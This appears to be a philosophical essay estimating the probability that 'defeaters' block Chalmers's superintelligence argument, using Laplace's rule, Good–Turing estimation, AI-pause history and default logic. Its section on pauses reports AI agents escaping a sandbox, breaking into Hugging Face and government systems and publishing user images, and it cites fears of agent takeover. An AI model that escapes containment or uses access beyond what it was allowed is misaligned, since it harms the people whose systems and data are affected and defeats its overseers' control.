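Laplace's rule can cover unknown defeaters because it needs no list of causes. Under the rule, if an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it won't happen in the next m years is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956, and nothing has stopped it for good in the 70 years since. The rule therefore gives a chance of 71/81, or 88 per cent, that nothing will stop it for good in the next 10 years, and 71/271, or 26 per cent, for the next 200.

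These figures depend heavily on when the count begins. A forecaster who asks how often industrial technology as a whole has stopped advancing can count about 250 years without a stop, and will get a 56 per cent chance of no stop in the next 200 years instead of 26. The rule's starting assumption is also odd, because in 1956, with no record to go on, it would have given AI an even chance of stopping permanently within its first year. The rule is best used to check a claim that the risk is tiny, because 70 years without a stop can't establish that the risk is as low as one in a million.

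A second technique, Good–Turing estimation, helps estimate the size of the catch-all. I. J. Good developed it from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes and published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before, which is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 8 species appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8 per cent.

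In an invented example, a historian collects 40 cases in which a promising technology stalled, sorts them by cause, and finds 6 causes that occur only once. The chance that the next stall will have a new cause is then about 6/40, or 15 per cent. This is the share of stalls that falls in the catch-all for unlisted causes, not the chance of a stall. If the listed defeaters have a combined probability of 0.25 and account for 85 per cent of the risk, the total is 0.25 / 0.85, or about 0.29, which leaves 0.04 for the catch-all. The estimate depends on how finely the historian sorts the causes. If "war" is split into "civil war", "invasion" and "blockade", more causes will appear only once and the catch-all will grow. The method also assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and superintelligence may be too unlike past technologies to meet that assumption.

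The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a reason to expect surprises. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence at the time as well as the prevailing ones did. Today's scientists are probably in the same position. Ord and colleagues give a good example, the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody knew that radioactivity existed.

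Some philosophers reply to Stanford that science now has far more people, who have searched much more thoroughly for alternative theories. This reply is weaker for superintelligence, because few people have searched for its defeaters. A better reply is that Chalmers's two kinds of defeater, bad circumstances and lack of motivation, cover every possibility, so even an unforeseen defeater belongs to a category that forecasters have already considered. But if Hadjichristidis and colleagues are right that people judge a category by its typical members, someone who estimates the probability of "bad circumstances" is thinking of wars and pandemics, and the estimate omits unforeseen defeaters.

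### Allowing for mistakes in the estimate

A forecaster may follow all these methods and still have made a mistake. Ord and colleagues developed a way to allow for this. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), but the reader wants P(X):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for defeaters, with "the argument is sound" in place of "no defeater occurs". In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

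"Probing the Improbable" splits the soundness of an argument into three parts (an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation) and collects evidence that each part fails quite often. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Models fail even when experts are careful. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

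Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety argument for the American collider had about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, which is over a million times that limit on the risk.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be for a particle collider. It matters less for most estimates of P(D), because the correction is large only when the original estimate is extreme. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an estimate of P(D) is unsound, and that P(D) would be 0.5 in that case. An estimate of 0.30 barely changes, rising to 0.32. An estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.059, almost six times as high, and an estimate of 0.99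 falls to 0.94. So this method mainly restrains people who are nearly sure whether something will stop AI.

A flaw in the argument for the premise itself, such as a mistake about brain emulation, lowers P(C | not D), so a forecaster should not also count it in P(D).

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

All these methods are built for events that the forecast itself doesn't affect. Earthquakes are like this, but motivational defeaters may not be, because governments and companies read forecasts, and a convincing warning that superintelligence is coming may lead to a ban that stops it.

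Suppose superintelligence has a probability of 0.9 if there is no ban and can't arrive if there is one. The chance of a ban is 0.1 if the published forecast for superintelligence is zero, and it rises by 0.06 for every ten percentage points in the forecast. An analyst who ignores her forecast's effect on the ban will publish 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This alarms people and raises the chance of a ban to 0.59, so the true probability of superintelligence falls to 0.37. If she then corrects her forecast to 0.37, people become less alarmed and the true probability rises to 0.61. Her forecast will match the true probability only if she publishes about 0.53.

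In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast can stay correct after people react to it under fairly general conditions, mainly that the reaction has no sudden jumps. But political reactions often jump. Governments might be sure to impose a ban if the published forecast is 0.5 or higher, and sure not to if it is lower. Then no published forecast can be right, because any forecast of 0.5 or more makes the true probability 0 and any lower forecast makes it 0.9.

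People's reactions to a risk may have little to do with its size. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the remote danger that gene-splicing experiments could release harmful new organisms. Slovic and colleagues report that speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and leaders in the field soon regretted speaking out. Talking about an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, so people tend to think it more likely, whatever the evidence.

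Reassurance can also backfire. Slovic and colleagues note that dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so floods become rarer but average yearly damage rises. Similarly, if everyone is confident that governments will step in before AI becomes dangerous, governments may face less pressure to do so.

This makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. If a warning leads to a ban and superintelligence never arrives, the warning will look mistaken, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster can avoid some of the confusion by publishing one figure that assumes nobody changes course and a separate estimate of P(C), which takes the likely reaction into account.

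### One way to combine the methods

A sensible procedure starts by defining the outcome and what counts as a defeater. If the outcome is superintelligence within fifty years, for example, only events that would prevent it for at least that long count. The forecaster then estimates how long superintelligence would take if nothing got in the way, and uses reference classes to set yearly rates for accidents, wars and shortages. She raises the probability of the catch-all category, which covers defeaters she hasn't listed, treats bans and loss of interest separately, and allows for errors in her own reasoning. At each stage she uses a low and a high figure.

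The counts above suggest a 1.2 to 1.6 per cent chance of a world war each year. Neither of the last two stopped technology for long, so perhaps a tenth to a third of such wars would hold off superintelligence for fifty years. That gives about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, and shortages and other disasters might add another 0.1 per cent. A first guess for the catch-all might be 0.05 to 0.2 per cent. It makes sense to double this, since even the mechanics gave "all other problems" only about half the probability they should have. The figures for bans are only judgements, and they already include the public's reaction to warnings.

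| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Years to superintelligence if nothing stops it | 10 | 50 |
| Wars, shortages and other listed disasters, per year | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Catch-all, per year | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Ban or loss of interest, over the whole period | 5% | 40% |
| P(D) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| P(D), allowing for a mistake | 0.12 | 0.62 |

In the low case, for example, the chance of no defeater is 0.998^10 × 0.999^10 × 0.95, or 0.92. The last row uses the same correction as before, a 10 per cent chance that the estimate is unsound and a P(D) of 0.5 if it is. The calculations simplify by treating the defeaters as independent, though a war could easily cause a shortage.

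So P(D) lies somewhere between about 0.1 and 0.6, and even this range may be too narrow. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 98 per cent sure contain the true figure, the true figure falls outside 20 to 50 per cent of the time, according to Slovic and colleagues. They also describe seven internationally known engineers who estimated the height at which an embankment would collapse. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did.

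Anyone who accepts these inputs can neither treat defeaters as negligible nor rely on one occurring. But if the premise has a probability of 0.95 and defeaters block the outcome, the forecast for superintelligence ranges from 0.36 to 0.84, so the estimate can't settle whether superintelligence is more likely than not. Two inputs account for most of the spread. Cutting the wait in the high case from 50 years to 10 lowers P(D) from 0.62 to 0.46, and cutting the chance of a ban from 40 per cent to 5 lowers it to 0.43. Either change alone would make superintelligence slightly more likely than not in that case. Better counts of past wars would improve the estimate much less than evidence about how fast AI is advancing and how willing governments and companies are to hold it back.

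## What has slowed or stopped AI development so far?

AI research has gone through long slumps and, recently, some short pauses. Forecasters have also predicted obstacles that never appeared. These cases are the closest thing to data on Chalmers's two kinds of defeater, unfavourable circumstances and lack of will.

### Shortages of money, data and power

The longest interruptions so far were the two "AI winters", when funders lost patience. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had delivered little of what its founders had promised, and the government then cut AI funding at most universities. American military funding shrank at about the same time, and large-scale funding did not return until around 1980. A second slump began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and lasted into the 1990s.

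Each AI winter set the field back several years. But funders left because the methods of the day did not work well enough, so the winters are better evidence of how hard AI was than of how often outside events slow it down. If Strevens's treatment of inflation and unemployment is the right model, a funding shortage caused by the research itself counts against the premises and is not a defeater.

More recent forecasts have predicted a shortage of training text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, predicting that models would use all public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date later because developers had found that carefully filtered web pages work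 about as well as books, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. The first predicted date has passed and models have kept improving, partly because companies now also train them on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The predicted shortage has caused no visible delay yet, although the revised range has only just begun.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that electricity and chips were the tightest limits on scaling, but that companies could probably still train a model by 2030 with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Whether they would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required was a separate question, which reflects Chalmers's distinction between having a capacity and being motivated to use it. The forecast period has four years left.

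The data forecast went wrong by comparing a growing need with a fixed supply, an error that could easily recur. People who run short of something look for substitutes, so a forecaster who reads a prediction that chips or power will run out in a certain year should consider a lasting halt that year much less likely than the prediction suggests.

Local opposition to data centres may be harder to get round. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Texas called during the campaign for a moratorium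 until the legislature could pass restrictions. The incoming senator wants to end a sales-tax exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concerns about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. None of these concerns is about superintelligence. The votes deliberately block buildings rather than AI itself, and their effect on an AI company is a shortage of sites and power. Companies can also build in the next county or in another country. It is too early to measure any delay, and 40 local defeats could delay many projects without slowing the whole field, though a moratorium across Texas would be more likely to slow it.

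### Pauses and proposed limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause, so the letter appears to have caused no delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI development "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer of 2026, and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of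 agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI research. The signatories say that these tools do not exist yet, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

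OpenAI has paused training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. On 25 September OpenAI suspended training again, the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Le Recul, a small French site, reported in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that by then OpenAI's models had got into four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The company gave no date for resuming training, but it released a new model four days later.

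Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers were suspicious, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

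Even if the delay is genuine, its effect may be tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher because the model behind the estimate understates it. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

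Amodei's other measure slows development more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the estimated delays if companies followed such a rule throughout. The first two columns are Lifland's medians, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model.

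| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

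These delays are all far too short to be defeaters, given that Chalmers allows centuries. They are still evidence about motivation, because a company in a close race accepted some delay without an accident forcing it to. That counts a little against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks companies should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that an international agreement is worth negotiating.

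Some proposals go further than a delay. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week earlier Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. In Chalmers's terms, such a limit could allow AI+ but block AI++, so it would be a defeater for his third premise only. It would also have to last, and a limit that rises whenever safeguards improve only sets a condition on building superintelligence. OpenAI's statement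 also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Governments have proposed more than they have done. The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks, which would regulate AI without stopping it.

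The only attempt to halt development outright is a lawsuit. According to Claims Journal (2026), nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers. The case has not delayed development so far.

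### Technologies that people held back

Since nobody has yet held AI back for long, people who think it possible usually point to other technologies.

The bans on human cloning are the clearest success. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person in almost thirty years. The bans have been easy to keep, though, because a cloned child would give a country no military or commercial advantage and the procedure would be dangerous for the child.

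Supersonic passenger flight failed largely for commercial reasons, though it can look like a case of restraint. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and Concorde, which flew from 1976 to 2003, had few seats and very high fuel bills. If the planes had been profitable, airlines would have had more reason to fight the ban. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it. The equivalent for AI would be a product that costs more than customers will pay, which is possible but seems unlikely given how much companies are investing.

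Nuclear power is a better match for AI because it also needs vast investment, large sites and the tolerance of neighbours. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with just over 100. Rising costs and slower growth in demand had begun to reduce orders even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and public fear and stricter regulation then made recovery harder. A mixture of causes can therefore keep a useful technology far below expectations for decades. But over the same period, France built enough reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity.

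The French case matters most for Chalmers's conclusion, because the conclusion comes true if anyone builds superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are a similar case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. That is a considerable achievement for arms control, but a treaty that left nine countries building superintelligence would not be a defeater.

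It is hard to name a case in which every country capable of building a profitable technology of great military value gave it up. Such a case would be a fair comparison for a lasting defeater. The lack of an obvious precedent doesn't prove that countries will keep developing AI, since few technologies have had developers who publicly warned that their product might escape human control.

### Is AI inevitable?

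Historians of technology tend to distrust claims that a technology is coming whatever anyone does, which people are tempted to make about advanced AI because there is no good precedent. David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories centred on successful inventions leave out the far larger number that failed or were abandoned, which makes progress look like a single track.

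Fisher and Severini (2025), scholars of government, apply a similar criticism to AI in *Making AI Inevitable*. They separate "strong transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the strong view in 1983, holding that we could be surer of the singularity than of the processes that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later presented accelerating progress as a law stretching back to the Big Bang. The historian Henry Adams had reasoned similarly in 1904, when he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

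Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical knowledge, and that the strong view carries a heavy burden of argument. They also point out that a country that thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive has every reason to build it first, and the resulting race makes the belief more likely to come true.

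This is a good objection to Vinge and Kurzweil. It is weaker against Chalmers, whose escape clause allows that people might choose otherwise, and it barely affects forecasts based on recent measurements of AI research. It is mainly useful as a warning against dropping the escape clause. "Superintelligence is coming, absent defeaters" allows for a decision to stop. Without "absent defeaters", the claim makes such a decision look futile, and so makes people less likely to stop.

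### A forecast from 2010

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040. Many forecasters now expect it sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He also notes that many sceptics remain.

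These forecasts change quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had a probability of under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. Since they were that surprised in August, they could be surprised again, in either direction.

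If they are roughly right, Chalmers was too cautious about how soon people would be *able* to build AI. Other forecasters expected it too soon. Chalmers mentions that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021. Those predictions failed because the forecasters misjudged the difficulty of the problem, not because of a war or ban. On the evidence so far, that kind of misjudgment has led to wrong dates much more often than any defeater has.

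The 2027 forecast is also conditional, since it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A 30 per cent chance of such a slowdown could bring the unconditional forecast below one half.

### Waiting until the danger is plain

Seventy years without a lasting defeater do not show that motivational defeaters are very unlikely. Governments might stop AI as soon as an AI system causes a disaster that kills thousands of people, or they might never stop it. No such disaster has happened, so the record so far would be the same in either case. More years without one would not help us tell which is true.

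The past few months are more informative, because the danger has become somewhat easier to see. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and none followed. In 2026, after agents had broken into other organisations' computers, two leading companies held back training and members of Congress drafted bills to block dangerous models. This fits the idea that restraint follows visible danger, and it is a reason to put the probability of a ban or loss of interest above the bottom of the 5 to 40 per cent range suggested earlier. It does not justify the top of that range, because the companies and governments involved have proposed conditions and delays but no permanent ban. AI is also becoming more valuable as alarm grows, which works against restraint.

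Restraining AI only after danger appears may also be too late. Reactors had been supplying American homes for two decades before Three Mile Island, and regulators had decades afterwards to respond. Regulators may have less time with AI. The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals in Congress that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it today, they would start in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have taken over AI research.

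## Can rules that hold only by default be chained?

Chalmers argues for superintelligence in three steps, each qualified by "absent defeaters". A reader who accepts all three premises still has to ask whether the conclusion follows from them. In ordinary logic, steps like these can be chained. If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Logicians call this property transitivity. Ordinary logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that followed from the old ones.

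Rules with exceptions have neither property. Penguins are birds and birds fly, but penguins don't fly. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can sensibly conclude that Tweety flies. She should drop that conclusion when she hears that Tweety is a penguin, although nothing she believed about birds in general was wrong.

High probabilities don't prevent this. If an island has 10,000 birds, of which 50 are penguins and all the others fly, the probability that a penguin is a bird is 1 and the probability that a bird flies is 0.995, but the probability that a penguin flies is 0. There are too few penguins to lower the figure for all birds by much.

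Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, show that the two probabilities in such a chain put no limit at all on the probability of the conclusion. The missing information is how common the As are among the Bs. Let x be the probability that a B is a C, y the probability that an A is a B, and t the share of As among all the things that are A or B. The probability that an A is a C is then at least

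xy − (1 − t)(1 − x) / t,

or 0 if that figure is negative. On the island t is 0.005, and the formula gives exactly 0. If the island had 5,000 penguins and still only 50 flightless birds, t would be 0.5, and at least 99 per cent of the penguins would have to fly.

### Logics for rules with exceptions

In the late 1970s, AI researchers wanted programs to use rules such as "birds fly" without checking for every possible exception. This requires a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can remove an old conclusion. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed one of the first such logics and described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn.

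A default rule in Reiter's logic has three parts: what one must already know, what must be consistent with everything else one believes, and what one may then conclude. For example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing else one believes rules out that Tweety flies, one may conclude that it does. An extension is a consistent set of beliefs built from the known facts by using every default that applies.

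Some sets of rules have more than one extension. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes two ways to respond. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so takes no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner thinks a rational person may hold either view. The penguin rules also have two extensions, because "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" both apply to a penguin. Most people want the more specific rule to take priority, and later versions of the logic let users rank the rules so that it does.

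A set of rules can also have no extension. Consider the rule "if nothing contradicts the arrival of superintelligence, conclude that governments will ban it and it won't arrive". Applying this rule produces a conclusion that contradicts the arrival, which removes the grounds for applying it. But without that conclusion, there is no reason not to apply the rule. Forecasters face the same problem when a warning would certainly lead to a ban and silence certainly wouldn't.

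Reiter's logic lets defaults chain as long as nothing blocks them. If Chalmers's premises are three defaults and we know nothing else, there is one extension, and it contains AI++. If we add a fourth default, that governments normally stop AI+ systems from building AI++, there is also a second extension without AI++, and Reiter's logic provides no basis for preferring one over the other.

Pollock keeps track of arguments instead of sets of beliefs. In a longer version of the swan example, Herbert, an ornithologist, tells me that not all swans are white, which rebuts my conclusion that they all are. Then Simon, whom I trust, tells me that Herbert is incompetent. That undercuts Herbert's testimony, so my original conclusion stands again, which philosophers call reinstatement.

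Arguments about AI can go through the same stages. "AI+ systems will be able to build successors, so they will" is a reasonable argument until someone shows that developers can make such systems unwilling to. A test in which the unwillingness wore off would reinstate the argument. Sometimes two arguments defeat each other and nothing settles the matter, as when one person says it is raining and an equally reliable person says it isn't. In such cases, Pollock advises believing neither.

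In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor looked for patterns of inference that many default logics could share. They model "if A, normally B" as the claim that B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. They reject transitivity, which would allow such claims to be chained. Penguins are birds by definition, so transitivity would apply every rule about birds to penguins. More generally, they prove that, given their other rules, accepting transitivity is equivalent to accepting monotonicity, the principle that every rule carries over to all its special cases. A rule like "birds fly" could then have no exceptions.

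### A safe way to chain

Kraus and colleagues keep a weaker rule, which they call Cut:

From "if A, normally B" and "if A and B, normally C", infer "if A, normally C".

The rule differs from transitivity only in the extra A in its second premise. In one example, we expect rain tonight, and if it rains, the horse Fireball should normally win tomorrow's race, so Fireball should normally win. The penguin argument doesn't fit this pattern because its second premise would have to be "penguins, which are birds, normally fly", which is false.

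Cut works because both premises are about the same situations. By the first premise, B is true in all the most normal A-situations. These must also be the most normal situations in which A and B are both true, since any more normal one would also be a more normal A-situation. By the second premise, C is true in all of them.

The rule also works with probabilities:

P(C | A) ≥ P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

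The right-hand side is the probability of getting from A to C through B, and there may be other ways to get from A to C. If each premise has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98.

The philosopher Ernest Adams had already built a logic on this idea. He treated a conditional as a claim that the probability of its second part, given its first, is very high. An inference is valid in his logic if we can make the conclusion as probable as we like, short of certainty, by making the premises probable enough. Cut is valid by this test. For example, if both premises have a probability of 0.9995, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.999. The penguin argument fails, because we could add ordinary birds to the island until "birds fly" was as close to certain as we liked, and the penguins still wouldn't fly. Judea Pearl adapted Adams's logic to default rules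 in *Logic and Probability*. The adapted logic has the same rules as one of the systems that Kraus and colleagues reached by thinking about normal situations.

"Very high" has to mean *arbitrarily* close to 1, because Cut fails for any fixed threshold below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which "normally" means "more than half the time". With its proportions, 9 out of 12 vegans are environmentalists, 6 of those 9 avoid palm oil, and no other vegans do. Vegans are then normally environmentalists, and vegan environmentalists normally avoid palm oil, but only half of all vegans avoid it. A threshold of 0.99 has the same problem, since two premises that just meet it guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 0.9801.

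### "Absent defeaters" as one strict condition

We can avoid default logic altogether by treating Chalmers's escape clause as a single condition. Let N mean that no defeater occurs at any point on the way to AI++. His argument then becomes:

1. If N, there will be AI.
2. If N and there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If N and there is AI+, there will be AI++.

So if N, there will be AI++. This inference is valid in ordinary logic, and its conclusion keeps the condition, as Chalmers's does. His text supports this reading because he treats it as true by definition that systems use their capacities when there are no defeaters. "Absent defeaters" is then meant to exclude every exception, not just the unusual ones.

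Chaining the premises requires a demanding condition, N. Chalmers says that defeaters could arise before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++, so N has to exclude defeaters at all three stages. N also has to hold for every generation of AI+ systems on the way to superintelligence, because the third premise covers them all. Chalmers mentions 100 generations as a possible limit.

It is even possible that N never holds. Suppose careless development always ends in disaster before AI++ (a situational defeater), and careful developers always decide to stop at AI+ (a motivational defeater). Every possible future then contains a defeater. "There will be AI++, absent defeaters" would be true, but only because there are no defeater-free futures in which it could be false. We can't tell from the argument's validity whether we are in that position.

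### Each clause as a separate default

People who say that something will happen "by default" usually mean that it normally happens, not that it always does. If Chalmers's premises are defaults of this kind, chaining them with Cut requires the second premise to hold in those futures of our own world that reach AI, and the third in those that reach AI+.

Chalmers's definitions make it less risky to chain his default premises. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) shows that the step from "if A, normally B" and "if B, normally C" to "if A, normally C" becomes valid if we add "if B, normally A". Chalmers defines AI as machine intelligence at human level *or above*, so any future with AI+ also has AI, and the extra premise "if AI+, normally AI" is certain. The inference from "penguins are birds" and "birds normally fly" to "penguins normally fly" lacks this kind of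 premise, because most birds aren't penguins.

The danger that remains is that people may have the wrong futures in mind when they judge a premise. Suppose a forecaster considers the third premise by imagining today's world with AI+ added to it. Companies are competing and governments fear their rivals, so she gives AI++ a probability of 0.95. But suppose also that human-level AI is dangerous enough to wreck any society that doesn't put strict limits on it. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures that reach human-level AI:

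| What happens after human-level AI | Futures | AI+ arrives | AI++ arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, and a disaster ends research | 100 | No | No |
| Limits allow AI+ but forbid AI++, and they hold | 890 | Yes | No |
| Limits allow AI+ but forbid AI++, and they fail | 10 | Yes | Yes |

AI leads to AI+ in 90 per cent of these futures, so the second premise is a good default. The forecaster multiplies 0.9 by her 0.95 and concludes that AI has about a 0.86 probability of leading to AI++. The true probability is 0.01. She may be right about what a competitive world would do with AI+, but in this example only worlds with limits ever reach AI+, and those worlds are cautious enough to try to stop there.

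Kraus and colleagues describe the distinction she missed. Some conditionals are about what would follow if A were true and the world otherwise stayed as close as possible to how it is now. Her 0.95 applies to a conditional of this kind. "If A, normally B" is instead about the situations in which A is normally true, which may differ from the present in many other ways.

They also separate "if A, normally B" from "normally, if A then B". The second can be true just because A is normally false. For example, a bird normally either isn't a penguin or flies, but penguins don't normally fly. Similarly, someone who thinks AI+ will probably never arrive can agree that, normally, either there will be no AI+ or there will be AI++. Agreeing for that reason doesn't help Chalmers's argument, because it means rejecting an earlier premise.

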